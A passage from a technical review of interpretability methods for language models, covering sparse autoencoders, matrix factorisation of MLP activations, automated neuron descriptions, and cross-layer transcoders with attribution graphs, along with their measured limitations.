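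Another obstacle was that training SAEs for a large model could take more compute than training the model itself. Bricken and colleagues calculated that for one MLP layer of 10,000 neurons, a dictionary with 100 features per neuron would have about 20 billion parameters.

In May 2024 the team reported SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model, in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024). It trained them on the residual stream halfway through the model instead of on MLP activations. The stream is narrower than the MLP's hidden layer, so the SAEs took less compute to train and run. The team also suspected that large models spread some features over several MLP layers, which it called cross-layer superposition. An SAE trained on one MLP layer would then find only fragments of such a feature. The residual stream sums the outputs of all earlier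 layers, so it should combine these fragments. The team chose the middle of the model because it expected to find abstract concepts there.

The three dictionaries had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Fewer than 300 were active on an average token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the features were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens. One of the remaining features responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, although the SAE had been trained only on text. When the researchers set it to ten times its normal maximum, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge.

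This was strong evidence that dictionary learning could find meaningful directions in a large commercial model, but only indirect evidence about its MLP activations. The residual stream at the middle of the model combines the original token with the output of every earlier attention and MLP layer. A feature found there could have come from attention, from one MLP layer or from several, and its direction does not identify any neurons. The result also does not show how hard it would be to decompose the much wider MLP hidden layers.

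The team compared a random subset of features with the neurons in all the earlier layers. For 82% of these features, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3. Randomly chosen features were also easier to interpret than randomly chosen neurons when Claude 3 Opus wrote and tested the descriptions. This shows that the SAE had not simply rediscovered neurons. But most of the residual stream features could still each have been built from a handful of neurons, and correlations with single neurons would not reveal it.

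### How much the reconstructions lose

Bushnaq complained that inserting an SAE into a model undoes much of the model's training. In GPT-2 Small, replacing the activations at one place with reconstructions that researchers considered fairly good raised the loss from about 3.3 to nearly 3.6. That is roughly the difference in loss between Pythia 410M and Pythia 2.8B, an open model with about seven times as many parameters.

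OpenAI had a similar result with a much larger model. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes an SAE with 16 million features, trained on GPT-4's residual stream. When the SAE's reconstruction replaced the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's training compute.

These figures come from replacing activations at a single place in the model. Explaining a whole model with SAEs would require inserting many of them, and their errors would add up unless they happened to overlap. An SAE can still be useful for detecting a concept or steering a model, since neither requires a complete reconstruction.

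### Different seeds, different features

If a model has one true set of features, different SAEs trained on it should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the random initial weights. Much of their work used the output of an MLP layer in Pythia 160M.

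Features have no fixed order, so Paulo and Belrose used an algorithm that pairs each feature in one SAE with a different feature in the other, making the pairs as similar as possible overall. They did this once with the encoder vectors and once with the decoder vectors. A feature counted as shared if it got the same partner both times, each time with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 (1 means the same direction, and 0 means perpendicular).

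Only 42% of features were shared between the Pythia SAEs, and only 30% between SAEs with 131,072 features trained on an MLP in Llama 3 8B. The share of unmatched features fell slowly as more SAEs were trained. With nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE still had no match in any of the other eight.

Agreement was lower with bigger dictionaries and higher with longer training. The effect of dictionary size is a problem because bigger models need bigger dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose mostly used TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the strongest features on each token. SAEs trained with the older penalty that Bricken and colleagues used were more stable. Earlier studies of GPT-2 with smaller dictionaries had found more than 90% agreement.

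Researchers also can't dismiss the unmatched features as noise. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1 on a test of how well the description identified text that activated the feature. Its closest match in the other SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to something else. A single SAE therefore misses features that a second one would find, and a good description doesn't mean that a feature will reappear in another SAE.

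Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, offer a partial defence of SAEs. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2's residual stream and found that most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. Removing stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. Descriptions of unstable features were also more often about fragments of words, with 38.9% containing the word "substring", compared with 11.3% for stable features.

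The unstable features from different runs also occupied much the same region of the space. Each SAE seems to divide that region along different axes. If so, different SAEs find roughly the same information in the model but represent it with different individual directions. This weakens the objection to using SAEs to find information, but not the objection to claiming that a particular feature is a unit the model uses. The experiments used the residual stream, so the results may differ for MLP layers.

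Good reconstruction also doesn't guarantee that an SAE has learned the same features it would learn from more data. For *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the residual stream of Google's Gemma 2 2B with different amounts of data and compared them with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, reconstruction was nearly as good, but only 2% of the features closely matched those in the reference SAE, compared with 29% with 50 million tokens.

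### Back to MLP activations with matrix factorisation

A different method returned to the hidden layer and kept the neurons in view. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, collect the activations of one layer on many tokens into a matrix $A$, with a row for each neuron and a column for each token. They then look for two smaller matrices whose product is close to it:

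$$A \approx ZY, \qquad Y \geq 0$$

Each column of $Z$ is a feature, written as an amount of each neuron. Each column of $Y$ lists how much of every feature one token contains. Here is a case with four neurons, three tokens and two features, where the factorisation is exact:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 4 & 0\\ 1 & 2 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 3\\ 0 & 0 & -3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0\\ 1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 & 0\\ 0 & 0 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$$

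The first two neurons fire together on the first two tokens, always in a ratio of two to one, so they become one feature. The other two fire together with opposite signs on the third token and become the second feature. The method is called semi-nonnegative because only $Y$ must have no negative entries. Features can therefore use either pole of a gated neuron, but they can only be added, not subtracted, to represent a token's activations.

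The algorithm starts from random matrices and alternately updates $Z$ and $Y$ to reduce the error. It keeps the neuron groups small by setting all but the largest few entries in each column of $Z$ to zero. Multiplying a column of $Z$ by the down projection gives the vector that the group adds to the residual stream. The method has no encoder to train, and $Y$ directly lists the tokens each feature came from.

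Shafran and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and GPT-2 Small, using between 100 and 400 features per layer. To test concept detection, they had GPT-4o-mini describe each feature from the text that activated it most. They then generated five sentences that fitted the description and five neutral ones, and compared how closely the model's activations resembled the feature in each set. More than 75% of features matched the fitting sentences better than the neutral ones, but this is a low bar because about half would do so by chance. The scores were similar to or better than those of public SAEs trained on MLP outputs, and clearly better than those of SAEs trained on the same activations with the same number of features. The researchers acknowledged that these small SAEs were hard to train and might improve with more tuning.

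In the steering test, researchers checked whether strengthening a feature makes the model write about the concept. The model continued the words "I think that" while they amplified the feature at seven strengths and in both directions. GPT-4o-mini rated the outputs for fluency and how well they expressed the concept, and only the best result for each feature counted. The factorisation beat SAEs in every layer tested. It often matched or beat a supervised method called difference-in-means, which subtracts the average representation of 72 neutral sentences from that of 72 sentences about the concept. Despite the supervision, this subtraction also picks up whatever else the sentences about the concept have in common.

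The comparison with public SAEs may not be quite fair. It compared all 100 features of a small factorisation with 100 randomly chosen features from much larger dictionaries, which probably contain many narrow concepts that are harder to steer towards.

The most informative experiment amplified parts of neuron groups in GPT-2. The features for the seven days of the week shared a core of neurons, and each also had some of its own. Amplifying the core raised the logits of all seven days by between 4.7 and 6.0. Amplifying the neurons that belonged only to Thursday raised the "Thursday" logit by 4.5 and lowered the logits of most of the other days. Amplifying Tuesday's own neurons raised the "Tuesday" logit by just 0.5, but lowered every other day's by at least 2.2. A core neuron would look vague or polysemantic if read alone, but it has a clear function within the group.

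It is unclear whether the method can describe a whole layer. Each MLP layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons, and a few hundred features cannot capture everything they do on varied text. The detection and steering tests do not measure how much of the layer's effect is missing. Shafran and colleagues do not settle whether the method would work with thousands of features, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that systematic large-scale comparisons with SAEs remain limited. As with SAEs, the features found may also depend on the random seed, since different starting matrices can lead to different solutions.

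## Automatic descriptions of single neurons, from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1

Transformers can have hundreds of thousands of MLP neurons, too many for people to describe by hand, so researchers use language models to describe them. OpenAI introduced the standard procedure in May 2023, several months before Anthropic used Claude to describe the features of its first sparse autoencoder. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 describe every MLP neuron in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters and 307,200 MLP neurons (48 layers of 6,400).

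### Explain, simulate, score

The procedure starts with running a large body of text through the model and recording how strongly each neuron fires on each token. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, report that OpenAI used 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens and picked out the five in which a neuron fired most strongly. GPT-4, acting as the explainer, received these excerpts as a list of tokens with their activations, rescaled to run from 0 to 10, and wrote a short description. GPT-4 then acted as the simulator. It saw the description and some new text, but not the neuron's real activations, and predicted a value from 0 to 10 for each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted values $s$ and the real ones $a$:

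$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)(s_t - \bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2 \, \sum_t (s_t - \bar s)^2}}$$

One description, quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI*, was "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment". Suppose the simulator applies it to a phrase of five tokens:

| Token | the | new | Batman | film | opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
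| Real activation | 0 | 1 | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| Predicted activation | 0 | 0 | 6 | 9 | 0 |

Both rows average 3, and the score is $57/\sqrt{56 \times 72}$, or 0.90. Suppose the neuron also fires at strength 4 on "onion" in recipes. If the test text includes a five-token phrase ending in "onion", and the simulator predicts 0 for all five tokens, the score falls only to 0.84. If the test text contains no recipes, the score stays at 0.90 and the neuron's response to "onion" goes unnoticed.

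Bills and colleagues also used a more direct test, which Atkinson and Feucht (2024) explain in their class notes, *Automated Interpretability*. Bills and colleagues replaced the neuron's real activations with the simulated ones while the model ran, and measured how much the model's predictions changed compared with holding the neuron at its average activation. This took a lot of computation, so they mostly relied on the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable proxy.

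### Low scores in GPT-2 XL

The average score was 0.151, according to Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*. About 1,700 neurons, or 0.6%, scored at least 0.8. In its announcement, which has the same title as the study, OpenAI took a score of at least 0.8 to mean that the description accounted for most of the neuron's strongest activations, and added that most of these neurons were "not very interesting". People wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 did.

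Scores were lower in later layers, and Lee and colleagues found that the 1,000 best-explained neurons were mostly in early layers. Scores also fell sharply with the size of the model being explained. OpenAI suggested that larger models might score worse because their later layers are harder to explain.

Poor scores could mean that neurons have no simple description or that GPT-4 failed to find one. Lee and colleagues tested whether the awkward list of tokens and numbers was one cause of failure. They instead showed the explainer ordinary text, followed by the tokens on which the neuron fired most. With GPT-3.5 as the explainer, this raised the average score for random neurons from 0.096 to 0.125. With GPT-4 it made almost no difference (0.121 and 0.124), so the format did not cause GPT-4's poor scores.

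Bills and colleagues also started from random directions in the activations of layer 10 and adjusted them to make their descriptions score higher. The resulting directions had an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. This fitted the view that neurons were the wrong units to describe, though directions optimised for a score would be expected to score well.

### Errors in the best descriptions

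In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) audited 300 of the neurons that had scored at least 0.8. They had GPT-3.5 list words and phrases that fitted each description and put them into sentences. They also searched a large corpus for text that activated each neuron. Only 64% of the phrases that fitted a description activated its neuron, and 50% of the phrases that activated a neuron fitted its description. For example, a neuron described as "days of the week" did not fire on "Thursday" in one sentence but did fire in a sentence about the Declaration of Independence.

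OpenAI's scoring missed such errors because it used only ten excerpts per neuron, five with top activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that fires on "2000" but that GPT-4 describes as responding to "2000 and 2001". If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", five random excerpts will include "2001" about 0.5% of the time. The description can therefore get a perfect score although half of what it predicts is wrong.

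The audit used a strict criterion, counting any activation above zero as firing even though GPT-4 had seen only the strongest examples. Anyone using the descriptions to search for neurons would still run into these errors. More than 30% of the descriptions also contain the phrase "related to", which makes it unclear what they predict. For example, a neuron described as "pizza and related food items" might or might not fire on "lasagne".

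### Twenty-five candidates for each pole

Choi and colleagues, at the research lab Transluce, described all 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model's MLP layers are gated, so they collected each neuron's strongest positive and negative activations separately and described each set. One neuron activates positively on phrases such as "east coast" and "Eastern Sierra", and negatively on places in the Pacific Northwest.

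The most effective change was to write many descriptions and keep the best. For each pole, a version of GPT-4o-mini trained for the task wrote 25 candidates, each based on 10 to 20 top passages. Candidates for the same neuron varied widely, and five samples for one in the last layer scored 0.01, 0.04, 0.08, 0.28 and 0.86. The best listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", while the worst mentioned only "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation".

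Choi and colleagues trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to score the candidate descriptions, because scoring so many with a large prompted model would have been slow and expensive. The trained model reads a description and a passage and predicts the activation on every token at once. They ranked the candidates on 20 new top passages and five random ones. The whole project cost about $21,000, or less than five cents per neuron.

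For comparison, one author described 100 random neurons by hand, using the same kind of passages and revising each description to raise its score. On new test passages, the automatic descriptions averaged 0.61 and the human ones 0.55. The automatic method had some advantage because it could choose from 25 candidates per neuron, while the human wrote about three. The trained simulator might also have learned to reward wording that people find less clear. When Choi and colleagues graded the same descriptions with a larger Llama model that they prompted but did not train as a simulator, the automatic descriptions still scored higher, but only by 0.38 to 0.34.

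Changing the simulator affected the scores far more than changing the writer did. The rise from 0.151 to 0.61 therefore does not mean a fourfold gain in understanding, especially since Choi and colleagues also used a different model and a higher proportion of top passages. Average scores fell from layer 1 to layer 11 and then rose again, so later layers are not always harder to explain. Llama 3.1 8B has about five times as many parameters as GPT-2 XL, but Choi and colleagues tested only Llama, so their results do not show whether scores still fall with model size when the method is better.

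The new pipeline still relied on top activations. Choi and colleagues noticed that neurons with a large influence on a particular output often fired below their top range, where the description might not apply. They also found "bible" neurons that were active on text unrelated to the Bible. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* reports that in image models, a neuron's impact on the output is spread quite evenly across all inputs. If that is also true of language models, a description based on the few passages that activate a neuron most strongly covers only a small part of what the neuron contributes.

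### Several descriptions for one neuron

A single sentence may be too short to describe a neuron that responds to several things, so *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) breaks the explanation into parts. GPT-4o writes broad explanations of the passages that activate a neuron most strongly, then splits them into sentences that each state one condition. An embedding model converts these sentences into vectors, and a clustering algorithm groups those with similar meanings. The method does not sort the passages themselves beforehand. One sentence from each group then goes through up to five rounds of revision. In each round, GPT-4o receives the earlier versions with their scores and proposes eight new ones.

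Liu and colleagues tested four layers in each of three models, using the 200 neurons per layer that fired most often. The ranges below are across layers:

| Model | Descriptions per neuron | Score before revision | Score after revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.5–5.5 | 0.33–0.46 | 0.39–0.52 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.2–2.5 | 0.45–0.60 | 0.55–0.66 |
| Qwen3 4B | 2.3–2.4 | 0.46–0.49 | 0.56–0.59 |

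Revision helped in every layer, but some improvement was almost guaranteed because the procedure keeps whichever version scores highest. The main comparison tested the method with and without revision, so it does not show whether splitting the explanation was worthwhile. A comparison with Transluce's descriptions consists only of examples.

The number of descriptions is also weak evidence that neurons are polysemantic. One Llama neuron received six, including "#" at the start of a Python comment, "+" in a record of code changes, unfinished code and faulty code. Another received three: the token "Rolla" (a town in Missouri), towns known for a particular institution, and towns anywhere in the world. A reader could reasonably summarize the first neuron as responding to computer code and the second as responding to place names. Goodfire's researchers later had AI agents run experiments on neurons,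 and concluded that most neurons in large models have one main function.

### Reading the weights in vocabulary space

A neuron's weights don't depend on the text the model processes, so reading them directly could avoid the bias towards top passages. The usual method uses the model's final matrix to score every token, as Anthropic did for its Arabic feature. But if a neuron's weight vector mixes several concepts, the highest-scoring tokens can be unrelated to each other.

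Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, try to separate the concepts with a method they call ROTATE. It relies on kurtosis, a measure of how much a set of numbers is dominated by a few extreme values:

$$\text{Kurt}(z) = \text{average of } \left(\frac{z-\mu}{\sigma}\right)^4 - 3$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of the token scores and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation. A vector that gives one token in a hundred a score of 1 and the rest 0 has a kurtosis of about 95. If it gives half the tokens a score of 1, the kurtosis is −2. In two models, Avrahamy and colleagues looked at neurons that earlier research had linked to single concepts. The typical neuron of this kind had a higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in one model, and 95% in the other.

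For a neuron with weight vector $w$, ROTATE searches for a vector $v$ of the same length that minimises

$$-\lambda \log(1 + \text{Kurt}(vU)) + 1 - \cos(v, w)$$

where $U$ is the model's final matrix. The first term favours vectors that pick out a few tokens, and the rest keeps $v$ close to the original neuron. The method then hides the tokens that $v$ picked out and searches again, up to 50 times. Each vector found this way is a "vocabulary channel". In a test on 50 Gemma neurons, different random starting points led to nearly the same channels, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9 between matched pairs. Features from different sparse autoencoders usually agree much less.

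Most of the tests used 100 random neurons from each of two layers per model, in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-it. For each channel of a neuron's gate vector, a language model wrote 40 sentences that fitted the channel's description and 40 neutral ones. The fitting sentences activated the neuron significantly more than the neutral ones for 71% and 58% of channels in the two Llama layers, and for 46% and 47% in the Gemma layers. Residual-stream features from public sparse autoencoders, matched to the same neurons, reached at most 49%, and random descriptions at most 25%. The channels are clearly related to what the neurons do, but more than half of those in Gemma failed this test.

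Avrahamy and colleagues then combined the channels into one description per pole and compared these with Transluce's for 150 Llama neurons. For each passage that had activated a neuron, another language model chose the description that explained it better. On passages ranked between 100th and 500th by activation, the model chose ROTATE's description in 63–69% of comparisons. This supports the complaint that descriptions based on top passages fit weaker activations poorly. But every test passage had activated the neuron, so the test could not penalize descriptions for being too broad, one of the errors that Huang and colleagues found.

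The choice of text also affected the results. Another method described each neuron from its raw token list and its top passages in the Pile, a large text collection. ROTATE nearly tied with this method when the test passages were also top passages from the Pile, and won more clearly when they came from a different web collection. ROTATE finds its channels without using any text, but it still depends partly on the Pile, because the language model that described the channels was also given Pile passages that activated them.

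### What triggers a neuron and what it does

OpenAI's announcement gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops. It might make the model start the next word with a capital letter, or it might help count sentences. In either case, "fires on full stops" would perfectly describe its activations but not its effect on the model. Similarly, the automatic description of the neuron that promotes "John" in Llama 3.1 8B does not mention the name. Some researchers therefore interpret neurons by their outputs instead.

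Huang and colleagues tested whether OpenAI's descriptions could be used to locate the neurons that a model uses for a concept. For example, a model that completes "The year after 2023 is" should answer 2001 if the neurons representing the year are given the values they had for "The year after 2000 is". They ran such tasks with numbers, verbs, times and places, swapping the neurons whose descriptions best matched the concept. On most tasks, this worked no better than swapping random neurons. Choosing neurons whose activations closely tracked the relevant tokens worked much better. In the first layer, the top 20% chosen this way accounted for 80% of the effect, so selecting neurons by description had missed influential ones. Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the answer.

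ROTATE can be applied to a neuron's output vector as well as its input vectors. Avrahamy and colleagues describe a neuron in layer 18 of Gemma-2-2B-it whose positive pole responds to technical text about negation and minus signs, and promotes words such as "negative" and "positive". Its negative pole responds to phrases about delay, such as "it wasn't until 1817", and promotes "until", "wait" and "didn't".

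To check the output channels, the researchers inserted a neuron's output vector into the model in place of a token and had the model describe its content. Removing a channel from the vector made that channel's tokens 87–90% less common in the answers, while removing a different channel made them slightly more common. This test shows what the vector can express when strongly amplified, but not how much the neuron affects predictions on ordinary text. ROTATE also detects only effects that appear as particular tokens, so it would miss neurons that track position or adjust the model's confidence.

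## Transcoders as a sparse substitute for the MLP layer

Describing a single neuron or SAE feature does not explain how it interacts with units in other layers. These interactions are hard to trace with SAEs because each feature is usually a mixture of many neurons. Tracing how a feature before an MLP layer affects one after it therefore means following the signal through a very large number of neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. A transcoder avoids this problem by replacing the MLP layer with a substitute that is easier to trace.

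### Predicting the layer's output from its input

Whereas an SAE reproduces its own input, a transcoder receives the same input as the MLP layer and learns to predict the layer's output. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, carried out the first detailed study of the idea. Their transcoder is a ReLU network with one wide hidden layer:

$$z(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

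Each hidden unit is a feature. Row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$, written $e_i$ below, is the direction in the residual stream that activates feature $i$, and column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$, written $d_i$, is the vector that the feature adds to the output. Training minimises

$$\|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i(x)$$

These equations have the same form as those of a plain MLP layer, but a transcoder has many more hidden units, and the penalty keeps most of them at zero on any given token. The transcoder doesn't include the original neurons, so researchers have to check separately whether its features match them.

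### Reading connections from the weights

Every transcoder adds its output to the residual stream, and later transcoders read from the same stream. So feature $i$ in an early layer contributes to the input of feature $j$ in a later layer by

$$z_i(x)\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

The first factor depends on the text, while the second is a fixed number that we can compute from the weights. If $d_i = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and $e_j = (2, -1, 0)$, the second factor is $1.2 - 0.8 = 0.4$. On a token where feature $i$ has strength 5, it adds 2 to the input of feature $j$, and at strength 10 it adds 4.

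SAEs on either side of an MLP layer don't allow this, because the effect of one feature on the other depends on which neurons are active in between, so the strength of the connection changes with the text. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a feature for Polish surnames that activates a later feature on one input. This doesn't show whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether Polish surnames always do. Averaging over many inputs gives a more general answer but hides how much the connection matters on any one of them.

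The same multiplication can trace a feature back to the vocabulary without running the model on any text. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 Small, Dunefsky and colleagues multiplied $e_i$ by the embedding of every token. The highest scores went to "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which are endings of European surnames, mostly Polish.

To find a whole circuit, the method starts from one feature on one input and finds the earlier features that contribute most to it. It then repeats the search from each of those, keeping only the largest contributions at every step. Some contributions come from other token positions through attention heads. The method multiplies these by the head's attention score but does not explain the score.

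In a blind test, Dunefsky and colleagues examined 50 random features from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE trained on the same layer's input in Pythia-410M. They found a pattern in 41 transcoder features and 38 SAE features, a difference too small to separate the methods. But 16 of the 38 SAE features seemed to fire on a single token regardless of context, compared with 6 of the 41 transcoder features. That leaves 35 transcoder features and 22 SAE features with a richer pattern.

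Dunefsky and colleagues replaced one MLP layer with a transcoder in each of three models, the largest of which has 1.4 billion parameters. For a given number of active features, transcoders kept the loss at least as low as SAEs did. The SAEs may have been at a disadvantage, because the researchers tuned the learning rate on transcoders and then used it for both.

### Cross-layer transcoders

Transcoders trained separately on each layer often find nearly the same feature many times over. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", Anthropic researchers found a chain of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, collapse such chains with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each feature still reads from the residual stream at one layer, but it can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

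$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. In a ten-layer model, a feature that reads at layer 3 has eight output vectors, one for each MLP from layer 3 to layer 10.

Training minimises the squared error of $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ summed over all layers, plus a penalty for each feature of

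$$\lambda \tanh(c\,\|W_{\text{dec},i}\|\,a_i)$$

where $\|W_{\text{dec},i}\|$ is the length of all the feature's output vectors joined together. The function tanh levels off at 1, so raising a weak feature is costly but raising a strong one further costs almost nothing. The penalty is therefore closer to a count of active features than the one in the first SAEs.

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs on a small 18-layer model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model. These are the results for the largest CLT for each:

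| Model | Features | Active features per token | Normalised reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer model | 10 million | 88 | 11.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30 million | 235 | 21.7% |

Bigger dictionaries helped in both models. But the CLT for Haiku had nearly double the error of the small model's CLT, even though it had three times as many features and more than twice as many active at once.

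### The replacement model

Ameisen and colleagues swap every MLP layer for the CLT's reconstruction and call the result a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the replacement model built with the largest CLT had the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of a varied set of prompts. They used only prompts that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence, which excluded easy tokens that even a poor substitute would get right. Errors build up across layers, because each layer's features receive slightly wrong inputs from the layers before.

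CLTs agreed with the original model more often than separate transcoders for each layer did, and they also did better on reconstruction error, sparsity and automated ratings of interpretability. Both did much better than the model's own neurons, but the neuron baseline was crude. It set every activation below a single cutoff to zero, using the same cutoff for all neurons. In a gated MLP, where neurons can have large positive or negative activations, a positive cutoff would remove all the negative ones.

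A replacement model that disagrees with the original half the time isn't much use as an explanation, so Ameisen and colleagues build a corrected version for each prompt they study. They run the original model, measure the CLT's error at every layer and token, and add these errors back in as fixed terms. They also fix the attention patterns and the denominators of the normalisation layers at their values from that run. The corrected version reproduces every activation and output on that prompt exactly, but this is no evidence that the explanation is right, because the error terms would compensate for the CLT's mistakes however large they were.

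### Building an attribution graph

With attention and normalisation held fixed, the only nonlinearities left are the features' own thresholds. Everything between one feature and the next is linear, and researchers can divide the input to each feature exactly among its sources. They draw the result as an attribution graph, which has four kinds of node: the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the possible next tokens. The edge from a source $s$ to a target $t$ is

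$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the linear routes between them, including routes through attention heads. Error terms have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because nothing in the graph explains them.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To decide which nodes to keep, Ameisen and colleagues ignore the signs of the edges, scale each node's incoming edges to add up to 1, and add up the strengths of all paths of every length:

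$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

Suppose an answer gets 60% of its input from one feature and 40% from an error term, and the feature gets half its input from a token and half from another error term. The token's influence on the answer is $0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.3$, and the remaining 0.7 comes from errors. The total influence of all the tokens is the graph's replacement score. For one example prompt, the score was 0.61 with a CLT and 0.37 with a separate transcoder for each layer.

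Pruning usually removes about 90% of the nodes while reducing the behaviour explained by about 20%. The graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Researchers then label the features and group similar ones by hand, because no automatic grouping method worked well enough.

### How Haiku adds 36 and 59

Addition is a good test because researchers can check every pair of two-digit numbers to see exactly when a feature is active. In Haiku's graph for 36 + 59, one set of features tracks the last digits. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 feed into a feature for the pair "6 and 9", which promotes answers ending in 5. Another set tracks the rough size of the numbers and gives a sum near 92, and the two sets together select 95.

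According to the graph, interfering with the last-digit features should change the last digit but not the rough size. Ameisen and colleagues tested this in the original model by reversing the sign of the "ends in 6" features. Haiku confidently answered 98, as though it had added 9 to 9 in the last column. Reversing the "ends in 9" features should have given 92, for 6 plus 6, but Haiku answered 91. The two sets of features are evidently separate, but the graph doesn't predict the exact effect of disturbing one of them.

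The features were difficult to interpret even in arithmetic. When the researchers relied on ordinary text examples, they thought a feature for the pair "6 and 9" represented a sum ending in 5. Features for less orderly subjects are presumably easier to mislabel.

### Prompts that the graphs do not explain

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to many kinds of behaviour in Haiku, including rhyming, refusals and hallucinations. They got a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the successes they describe in detail are not typical.

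Attention causes many of the failures. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops after "Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph traces this prediction to the earlier "Sally" but doesn't show that the model attended to it because it followed "Aunt". Multiple-choice questions have the same problem. Asked when the Second World War ended, Haiku chooses option B, and the graph shows only that the model copied the letter from the option it had already marked as correct. The graph doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as the answer.

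Other graphs consist mostly of error terms. In one example from Ameisen and colleagues, Haiku refused a malware request written with scrambled spelling and capital letters. Almost every node on the scrambled words was an error term, so the researchers couldn't trace the source of the refusal. Graphs also leave out inactive features by default, even though a feature's inactivity can matter. Haiku has features that promote saying it can't answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. Explaining why the model invents a fact about a stranger may require knowing why a "can't answer" feature stayed inactive.

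Larger dictionaries reduce the errors but can make features too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all twelve. In larger CLTs, each feature was active on fewer of the prompts.

### Open models of up to 14 billion parameters

In May 2025, Anthropic released a library for building attribution graphs on open models (*Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools*). Researchers from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire and Google DeepMind then jointly produced replications and extensions, which Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath introduced on the website Neuronpedia. The library requires pretrained transcoders. Michael Hanna and colleagues published a set for five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2 provides transcoders for Gemma 3 models. These releases make it much easier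 to compare models of different sizes from the same family.

Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, used both sets to study agents that store facts from conversations. The Qwen3 transcoders have 163,840 features in every layer. For each step of the agent's work, they switched off the ten features that appeared most often in the graphs and compared the effect with switching off random features from the same layers. The ten features for deciding whether to add, update or delete a memory already mattered in the smallest Qwen3 model. The ten for extracting the fact first had a detectable effect at 4 billion parameters. Gemma 3 showed the same order at 1 and 4 billion parameters.

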